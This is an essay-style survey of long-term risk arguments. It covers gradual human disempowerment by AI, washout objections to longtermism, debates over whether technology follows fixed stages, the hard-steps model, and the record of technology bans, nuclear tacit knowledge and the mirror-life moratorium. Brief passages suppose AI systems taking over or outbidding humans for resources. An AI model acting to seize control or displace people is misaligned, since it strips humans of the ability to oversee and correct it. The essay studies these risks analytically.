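MacAskill's central examples involve somebody who wants to control the future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone planning it. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, but that reason would disappear if AI systems did nearly all the work.

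In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their labour. Past machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply, leaving workers few jobs to move to. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would see less point in spending years on training, which would give employers more reason to use machines.

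Each change would make the others harder to resist. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend those profits lobbying for weaker rules and persuading the public to accept them. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less to fear from a strike. Even if people saw what was happening, their votes, wages and purchases might no longer have much effect.

People could lose control without becoming poor. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford necessities. Either way, there might be no particular day on which humanity lost control. A company could rehire its staff after any one of these steps, and a parliament could repeal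 any one law, but at some point no one could afford to reverse enough of them together to regain control.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also argues that a catastrophe could build up gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a further shock. She illustrates the usual view with Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

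In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, automation has put millions out of work, and criminals can break into household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh includes a final event. But a healthier society might have survived the same attack, so most of the cause lies in the damage that came before it.

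One objection to her account is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. That is good evidence that a crisis can spread across the world, but it doesn't show that people could never rebuild afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues explain more directly why the loss might be permanent. They argue that the process that causes it also removes people's means of reversing it. Their argument is weakest in assuming that AI will replace nearly all human work. If people remained essential to even a few important industries, they would keep some bargaining power.

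### Whether the effects wash out

Many people who care about the far future doubt that they can affect it except by preventing extinction. They expect the effects of other actions to "wash out", meaning that after some date they make little or no predictable difference to how good the world is. Empires, religions and dynasties have come and gone, and few of their founders could have predicted what would follow.

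MacAskill replies that some past effects have lasted. A species humans wiped out centuries ago is still extinct, and an early invention made every later generation richer by bringing forward the inventions that built on it. He also compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but it gives no reason to think this one will, so the argument has to rest on the particular technologies.

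He also questions whether extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Failing that, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. If the replacements were likely to do as well as humans, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than people suppose. The same problem arises with an AI takeover, because the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who thinks that outcome is worse is already making a judgement about the quality of the far future.

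The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the objection further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that nobody can be justified in believing that anything people do now will have more than a negligible good effect a billion years from now. If humanity locked in good values, and there were only a 1% chance every million years of something undoing them, their chance of lasting a billion years would be about 0.004%.

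That calculation assumes a constant hazard rate, but MacAskill expects the hazard to fall as rulers or institutions become more secure. If the 1% risk halved every hundred million years, the chance of lasting a billion years would be about 13%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a settlement that has already lasted a long time would keep getting safer, and no institution is old enough to provide evidence.

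Schwitzgebel also doubts that people can tell which actions would help. He imagines a nuclear war with a 5% chance of killing everyone, which frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He thinks such stories are easy to invent and almost impossible to check, and he is not recommending a war.

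This is a serious problem for most attempts to influence the far future, but less so where something preserves the original conditions. Someone who can see that a cruel dictatorship would be bad in its first century can judge its ten-thousandth century the same way, if the same dictator is still in charge. The problem is greater for MacAskill's looser cases, such as the effect of an American or Chinese victory on a world that has since changed completely.

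### Copying errors, rivals and changes of mind

An institution that lasted for millions of years would have to copy its rules and machines many times, and small errors might add up. Comparing several copies would catch most of them. If each of nine copies had an independent 1% chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that a majority went wrong at once would be about one in 80 million. Comparing copies would not catch a mistake in the original, because every copy would share it. The original might also be a poor guide to circumstances its makers never imagined. If James Madison could be consulted today, he could explain what he meant in 1787 but might have little useful to say about AI.

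Rivalry is harder to rule out. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary asks what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI-enforced institutions had conflicting values. They might compete until some destroyed others, and natural selection would then determine which values survived. Strong defences or an enforceable treaty could prevent this, but relying on either requires further predictions about technology. If attack were easier than defence, the future might stay open as long as the rivals kept fighting.

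People might also change their minds. Schwitzgebel thinks that if future generations are creative and intelligent, their ancestors are unlikely to bind them forever to today's values. He adds that a system too rigid to adapt might fail when it met an unexpected danger. MacAskill would answer that designed successors might never want to rebel, and that a constitution could allow policy changes while protecting a few basic aims. That is possible, but the more freedom a constitution allows, the more chances people have to reinterpret those aims.

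### Relying on technologies that do not exist

Nobody has built an AI system that could enforce a constitution for even a decade, copied a human mind or settled another star. Some writers who take lock-in seriously admit that little work supports it. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

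MacAskill's argument does not depend on every technology on his list, because several could serve the same purpose. For example, a regime with reliable AI enforcement might not need immortal rulers. But he expects AGI to produce most of the other technologies, so if AGI came much later than he expects, or sped up science much less, nearly all of his mechanisms would be delayed together.

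## The view that technology does not advance through fixed stages

MacAskill's argument relies on inventions arriving in a particular order, with AGI first, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model describes all of technology with one number. Some scholars deny that inventions arrive in a fixed order or that technology has a single level. If they are right, it may make no sense to ask how far humanity has advanced or how dangerous the next stage will be.

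### Ladders and scales

In *Ancient Society* (1877), the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan ranked every society on a single scale from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, using particular inventions to mark the stages. Barbarism began with pottery, its upper stage with iron smelting, and civilisation with a phonetic alphabet. Morgan classed the Hawaiians as savages because they made no pottery, although they had kings and irrigated fields. His criteria also placed the Inca below upper barbarism because they had neither iron nor an alphabet, even though they governed perhaps ten million people.

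In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow proposed five stages of economic growth: traditional society, the development of preconditions for growth, a "take-off", a drive to maturity, and mass consumption. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries which industrialised late often did so without the supposed preconditions. Britain had relied on private savings, German firms relied more on banks, and in Russia, where both were scarce, the state raised much of the money.

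In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they use. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilisation uses about as much as is available on its planet, Type II the output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan turned this into a continuous scale, where P is power in watts:

K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives it a score of 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. If energy use grows smoothly, a civilisation must reach Type I before Type II, because Type II is defined by higher energy use. But this order does not determine which machines people will build on the way. A country that replaced all its old light bulbs with efficient ones would lower its score, because it would use less energy.

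Historians can check whether all societies acquire inventions in one fixed order. If they do, no society should have a later invention without the earlier ones. The Maya wrote a zero but had no iron tools, while the Romans had iron tools but no zero, so no single order fits both.

### The claim that people discover the tech tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a modern version of the idea in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that physics and economic incentives have largely settled the future, and that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. In their view, people can hurry or delay an invention but cannot avoid it.

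Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions follow quickly once their preconditions exist, often from several inventors at once. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They also point out that isolated societies converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

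They acknowledge two apparent exceptions. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and nobody has cloned a human. They reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas can replace it, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider the real test to be a technology that has no substitute and quickly offers a large advantage. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery did not prevent the designs from spreading abroad.

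Luke Drago, the founder of another AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism* that this narrows Barnett and colleagues' claim from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. If the only way to identify a decisive technology is to see whether people develop it, no evidence could count against the theory. This is a fair objection, but a determinist could meet it by listing the decisive technologies in advance. Franck's committee, for instance, knew how powerful nuclear weapons would be before anyone had tested one.

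Drago also disputes the evidence of convergence. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Inca had llamas and used them as pack animals. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states with complex bureaucracies.

The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is also selective. Barnett and colleagues could have compared the Spanish with Aboriginal Australians, who had been isolated for far longer and had no cities, kings or metal tools. In a fair test, researchers would choose the societies and technologies before looking at the results. The similarities do suggest that large farming societies face common problems and often solve them in similar ways, but this is a much weaker claim than that inventions come in a fixed order.

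### Accidents and small groups

*Human agency at stake* summarises another reply to the Mechanize essay, which is that a few people and moments have far more influence on history than all the others. If so, small differences at those moments would make technological histories diverge. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had believed him, they might have started a nuclear war.

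Petrov's decision may have affected whether people could go on inventing things, but it doesn't show that they could have invented them in a different order. An accident that stops one inventor makes little difference if another is a few months behind. Accidents matter more for projects that only one or two governments would ever pay for. Drago gives the example of the race to the Moon. He thinks it produced technologies that might otherwise have taken decades longer, because two rival governments were willing to ignore ordinary economic incentives.

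*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that complete determinism ignores the possibility that humanity will become better coordinated. A civilisation that could act on shared intentions could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. This is a reasonable objection to calling a technological path "inevitable", though better coordination would not help much with technologies that arrive before it.

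### Whether technology has a level

The archaeological sequence of stone, bronze and iron does not fit much of sub-Saharan Africa, where people went from stone tools to iron without a Bronze Age. More recently, many African households got mobile phones without ever having had a landline. People who adopt a technology can often skip steps that its inventors could not, and these households could do so partly because engineers elsewhere had already spent a century developing telephone networks.

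New techniques also do not always replace old ones. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 had more than 3,000 tanks and about 600,000 horses. Some techniques disappear for many centuries, as Roman concrete did. Any overall ranking of societies by their technology would depend on how much weight the historian gave each technology.

Two societies could have the same overall technology score even if one had excellent vaccines and crude weapons and the other had the reverse. In a model of growth and risk where the hazard depended only on that score, both would face the same danger, which is hard to believe.

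This objection weakens Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest result less than one might expect. The result requires only that faster progress take our civilisation through the same combinations of technologies as slower progress would, even if other civilisations would develop technologies in a different order. This condition would fail if weapons development sped up more than vaccine development.

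### The charge of determinism

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the dominant approach to existential risk for relying on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops according to its own logic and largely beyond human control. They say that most scholars of science and technology in society reject this belief. In their view, it leads researchers to focus on the dangers of each new invention and neglect the political and economic reasons why people develop it. As a result, they argue, researchers dismiss bans as hopeless and ask only whether protective technologies can be developed first.

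Some researchers hold a more careful version, in which military and economic competition forces states to build anything that gives a strong strategic advantage. Cremer and Kemp offer two kinds of counterexample. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty banning such methods seems to have curtailed further research. In early industrial Britain, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many people badly needed work.

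The steam engine shows that the more efficient machine isn't always adopted, but Barnett and colleagues could reply that cheap labour is an economic incentive too. Weather control is a weak test because it is unclear whether it gave the Americans much military advantage.

The charge also needs qualifying for Bostrom, because his technological completion conjecture leaves the order of inventions open. Anyone who recommends differential technology development must think that people can change that order, so they cannot believe in fixed stages. Cremer and Kemp have a better, practical objection. They ask why speeding up some technologies and slowing down others worldwide should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They add that if people cannot avoid dangerous technologies, humanity is already in the kind of lock-in that these writers fear.

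### A history of inevitability

Claims that technology has a destination are older than computers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace some of them to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on how quickly coal production doubled. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

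In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that a technological "singularity" was coming, after which life as people know it would end. He was more certain that it would happen than about how it would happen. Ten years later he added that competition would drive people towards it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that progress in each technology eventually levels off, but argues that newer technologies that improve faster keep replacing the old ones. He sees the overall pattern as exponential growth that goes back to the beginning of the universe.

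Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis thinks the whole process will level off as well. In 2005 his own curves led him to expect internet use to settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. Fisher and Severini argue that Kurzweil and Modis both assume one kind of curve describes very different historical processes, and that no one can tell from the data which kind is right.

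The failure of Adams's predicted date shows how little a smooth curve explains. A law of acceleration describes only the speed of invention, so it would hold equally well if people had made the same number of inventions in a different order. The failure does not refute later forecasts about AI, which rest on different evidence.

Fisher and Severini also warn that believing a technology is inevitable can help make it so. If companies and governments are certain that somebody will build AGI, each has a reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini expect that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

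### How much of the order has to be fixed

A defender of stages can drop the claim that all technology follows a single sequence and still hold that particular technologies require others first. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses. Drago agrees that most technologies depend on earlier ones, and argues only that people can choose what to work on next.

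Fixed dependencies can leave a great deal of freedom. Suppose that five inventions lead to a weapon, each needed for the next, and five others lead in the same way to a defence against it. If neither series depends on the other, there are

10!/(5! × 5!) = 252

possible orders for the ten inventions. The weapon is complete before the defence in half of them. Every step within each series is fixed, but nothing about the technology decides whether the protection comes in time.

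It is hard to tell from history which earlier inventions a technology actually needed. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* describes a project to put all major inventions on a timeline, with the connections between them. It links the revolver, which goes back to the 1500s, with the movie camera. This link shows how the movie camera came about, but inventors might have reached it another way.

The view that invention will eventually produce a ruinous technology depends very little on technologies arriving in a fixed order. It requires only that a dangerous capability depend on knowledge that people will want for other reasons. Predictions that one particular technology will arrive before another depend much more on a fixed order.

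### The hard-steps model

The most exact stage model concerns the evolution of intelligent life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. He saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to a star's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should have appeared on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, and that humans live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

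He suggested that evolution had to pass through a few "hard steps". Suppose that n steps must happen in order within a window of length T. Once the earlier steps are complete, step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per year. It is hard if its average waiting time, 1/λᵢ, is much longer than T. The probability density for steps at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂−t₁)) × … × λₙe^(−λₙ(tₙ−tₙ₋₁)) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ

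The exponentials are all close to 1 because each λᵢ is tiny compared with 1/T. The times have dropped out, so all possible timetables are about equally likely. Adding them up gives the chance of completing every step:

P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ/n!

On the planets that succeed, the density of each timetable is the first expression divided by the second. The λ's cancel, leaving n!/Tⁿ, which is also the density for n points dropped at random on a line of length T and numbered from left to right.

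The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps. If the two ends of the line are joined to make a circle, the join acts as one more random point, so no gap has any reason to be longer on average than another. Each therefore averages T/(n + 1), and the expected time of step r is

rT/(n + 1)

Suppose the window is six billion years and there are two hard steps, the first taking 100 billion years on average and the second a trillion. About one planet in 5,600 completes both. On those planets, the first step happens after two billion years on average and the second after four billion, even though the second is ten times harder. Making the second step another ten times harder would cut the number of successful planets to a tenth but would hardly change the dates.

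Hanson (1998) points out in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the early appearance of life on Earth is weak evidence that life starts easily, because even an extremely unlikely first step would have to come fairly early on any planet that had time for the later steps.

The time left after the last step should also average T/(n + 1), so dividing the time already used by the time remaining gives a rough estimate of n. Carter first assumed that the Earth had been habitable for about five billion years and would remain so for another five, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate studies suggested that only about one billion years remain, so Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Watson's (2008) best guess was four.

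### Whether the steps were really hard

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and humans. The gaps between them average about 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

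This apparent success for the model is almost too neat, because the steps should be evenly spaced only on average, with individual gaps varying a great deal. If all five steps were hard, there would be only about a 10% chance that the longest of the four gaps between them was no more than three times the shortest. Hanson and Watson had also proposed roughly even spacing as a test for hard steps, and this may have influenced which candidates seemed plausible.

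These steps are usually called hard because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for this. The first organisms to succeed may have prevented others from following, by taking the available food and space or by changing the environment. Early life, for example, could have stopped life from starting again by filling the air with oxygen. Alternatively, a step may have happened several times, but only one line survived.

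Biologists long thought, for example, that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria directly into the parts that carry out photosynthesis. They then found a group of amoebas whose ancestors had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species in the group are known. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, scientists would probably never have known about them.

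Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to conditions on Earth. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history, however easily intelligence evolves. On this account, environmental changes opened a series of windows for new forms of life, which evolved fairly soon after each window opened.

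In 2007, Carter treated the rise of oxygen as a consequence of biological steps that might themselves have been hard. Mills and colleagues reply that models suggest an oxygen-rich atmosphere was only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved. They accept that a geological version of the hard-steps model would remain viable if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, and they do not claim to have disproved Carter's. Telescopes may help to settle the question by showing whether oxygen is common on Earth-like planets. If it is, neither photosynthesis nor the rise of oxygen could be very hard.

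### From evolution to invention

The economist Robin Hanson extended the sequence into the future. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes his list of nine steps from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. Since nobody has seen such a civilisation, he argued that at least one step must be extremely unlikely, and called this the Great Filter. If the past steps were easy, the filter may lie ahead, perhaps because civilisations destroy themselves. Mills and colleagues note, however, that most people who search for alien signals don't find this absence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

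Carter's mathematics does not carry over easily to technology. In his model, evolution has no goal, and completing one step does not speed up the next. But inventors know what they are looking for, and inventions such as writing and computers make later ones easier. People made stone tools about three million years ago, farmed about 12,000 years ago, wrote about 5,000 years ago and built steam engines about 300 years ago. In a chain of hard steps, the gaps would not tend to shrink like this.

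Counting person-years of work instead of calendar years might restore the even spacing, since more people make more attempts. But the steps would still have to be hard in Carter's sense, meaning that most civilisations would run out of time before completing them. If several inventors often succeed at once, most inventions must be easy once their preconditions exist. Barnett and colleagues' account of technology is therefore closer to Mills's series of windows than to Carter's series of lucky accidents.

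The explanations that Mills and colleagues give for single origins also weaken the argument from convergence. Once a technology is established, people have less reason to develop another way of doing the same job, and failed alternatives may leave no trace, so the survival of one method does not show that it was the only one possible.

*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo a completed step. If such disasters are common, the histories that succeed tend to be those in which the next step came quickly, before a disaster could strike, so the expected gaps between steps are no longer equal.

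The model is least informative about dangerous inventions. Carter's steps allow any number of failures before a success. Hanson (2020), in *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?*, contrasts these "try-try" steps with "try-once" steps, which a planet or civilisation either passes immediately or fails for good. An invention that could destroy its inventors is closer to a try-once step. It reduces the number of civilisations that survive but takes up no time, so the danger cannot be inferred from the survivors' timetable. Only about one civilisation in a thousand would pass ten such steps with even odds at each, but its dates of invention could match those of a civilisation that had never been in danger.

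## Whether technologies can be stopped or lost, and civilisations rebuilt

If inventions do not come in a fixed order, people might be able to leave a dangerous one undeveloped. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called this "relinquishment". A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog describes parts of his account of the risks as outdated, but says he raised an important and neglected question: whether a society could delay or give up a powerful technology to protect its long-term future. Most arguments about ruinous inventions depend on the assumption that societies cannot delay or give them up, and will not forget how to make them. Those who fear collapse have the opposite worry, that people could lose useful technology and never get it back.

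### What has made bans work

Sandberg surveyed attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found a mixed record. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it. Governments have spent decades trying to suppress recreational drugs, yet production is still widespread, and the main harm has been to scientific research on the drugs. A 2006 US law restricted online gambling more effectively by forbidding banks and card companies to process the payments.

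None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, but he concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide and enforce the rule. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

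The ban on blinding laser weapons is one of the clearest successes in stopping a technology. States agreed to it in October 1995, when a Chinese company was already advertising such a weapon, and it took effect in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it was the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that they had banned a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. Armies have shown little interest in blinding lasers since, though some have developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors.

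Blinding lasers were fairly easy to ban, because an army without them still has many other ways to stop enemy soldiers. The convention that bans them has done less about weapons that the major powers want. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries pressed for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and because the convention works by consensus, its members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028.

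Human reproductive cloning also shows the importance of demand. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, most countries condemned or banned cloning people. Sandberg says these bans succeeded because hardly anyone wants a cloned child. The method was also inefficient, producing only one lamb, Dolly, from 277 attempts. Editing the genes of embryos met similar disapproval but had greater possible benefits, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited.

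The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. It required a licence to export encryption software because it feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it. But encryption code can be printed as text. The makers of PGP, a program for encrypting email, published its code in books, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. To comply with the rules, American companies sold foreign customers software with weaker 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days. The government dropped most of the controls around 2000, but many websites continued to support the weaker encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit it.

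The writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog The Technium that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. He says Japan outlawed guns for a century and Ming China outlawed ocean-going ships for three centuries. Sandberg considers the length and effect of the Chinese ban highly debatable. Kelly's chart of these bans also includes only those that have ended, so a recent ban could appear on it only if it was short. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, would be missing because it still holds. The chart would therefore show some decline in the length of bans even if they lasted as long as ever.

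A ban can delay a technology for a long time even if some people evade it. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being developed each year, and a ban lowers that to 1%. The chance that it is developed within fifty years then falls from over 99% to about 40%. That reduction would be enough for human cloning, since one cloned baby would not endanger anyone else. For a pathogen that could do its harm after a single release, the ban would help mainly if people used the fifty years to prepare a defence.

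### Whether the atomic bomb could be forgotten

Governments have been able to restrict nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to make, but Franck's committee assumed that the knowledge itself was permanent. The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi dispute this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compares it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. If the designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted the bomb later would have to reinvent much of it.

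Their study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that once there was enough plutonium, the rest would be easy. The first plan allowed for 43 people. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, mostly because practical tasks the physicists had thought simple proved very difficult.

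MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. By the late 1980s they had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they still counted a prediction as good if the explosion came within 25% of it. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. There were only about fifty good designers in the country.

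Countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb spent years on the work, even when they had a detailed design or experienced scientists. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American design in 1945, and Stalin gave the work top priority. It still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Officials questioned the chief designer's request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and it took five years. Some of its explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. American officials said that Pakistan received a complete, tested design from China and still spent several years learning to make part of it work.

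MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this evidence doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skill, because each of these countries was building an industry to produce plutonium or enriched uranium at the same time. The first tests also seem to have succeeded in every other country that had tested a bomb by 1995. If the most important knowledge could not be written down, one might expect some of these tests to have failed. However, North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and many experts regard it as a partial failure.

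A later American case separates the two causes better. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified material for one of its warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the experts had left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem and fell a year behind. Its scientists eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important and that modern purification removed. So a rich country with working examples in storage had lost the ability to make part of its own bomb within about twenty years, though it recovered that ability fairly quickly once it tried.

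Rebuilding a technology should usually be easier than inventing it. The Manhattan Project pursued two materials and two designs because nobody knew which would work, and its successors could concentrate on one. They also knew that the bomb was possible. Britain's 1952 test persuaded the French that a country could build one without being a superpower. Later programmes could buy equipment that Los Alamos had to invent, and workers trained in nuclear power or military explosives already had some of the skills. Four countries are known to have moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had.

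Iraq shows the limits of these advantages. It bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and collected the published research, but after about fifteen years it had neither enough enriched uranium nor a finished design. This was partly because an Israeli air raid had disabled its reactor in 1981. An inspector suggested that the design the Iraqis were considering was so unstable that it might go off if it fell from a desk.

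MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a group which obtained stolen fissile material and cared little about reliability might be able to take a short cut. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. Friction could make disarmament much safer if it gave inspectors time. If inspectors had a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret weapons programme, they would miss a three-month programme about 91% of the time, but a four-year one only about 24% of the time.

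The economist Thomas Schelling expected the shorter figure to be closer to the truth. Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) quotes his description of a disarmed world in which a dozen governments keep plans and equipment for rebuilding their arsenals at a moment's notice. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, because whoever rebuilt first could threaten everyone else. Governments that feared this would keep training weapons designers, so the skill would not fade.

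Governments therefore have to choose to forget a technology. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes this as "unmaking" the whole system that supports nuclear weapons, including its materials, institutions and skills and the meaning people attach to having a bomb. If rivals trusted each other enough to do this, the time needed to rebuild the weapons could grow from weeks to years. That would widen the margin for error, but only for technologies that need a large organisation. It would not help with anything like Bostrom's "easy nukes", which one person could make from a short description.

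### Mirror life

Biologists now have a chance to stop a dangerous technology before anyone has built it. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium, which no one has made, would be a living, reproducing cell with all of this reversed.

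Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because living things recognise each other by shape. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that enzymes and important parts of the immune system often cannot act on mirror-image molecules. The body might therefore fail to detect a mirror infection until it was far advanced. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either. A mirror bacterium would be able to digest fewer of the nutrients around it, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says the lack of predators might let it spread anyway.

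On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to any attempt to create a mirror organism. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and published a 299-page technical report alongside their article in *Science*. Several had hoped to make mirror organisms themselves but changed their minds while studying the risks. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes their warning that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They thought the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

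The warning about mirror bacteria is inferred from the behaviour of ordinary cells and isolated mirror molecules. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). Nobody can settle the matter by experiment without making a mirror bacterium. The scientists who gave the warning oppose creating one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and it is hard to see where that evidence would come from.

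Other bodies have responded quickly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025, and in Manchester a few months later, to discuss the dangers. The National Academies in the United States held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which some of the scientists behind the warning now organise meetings. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", and noted that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, as BBC Science Focus reports. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to ensure that nobody creates mirror life, and another conference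 followed in Singapore in September.

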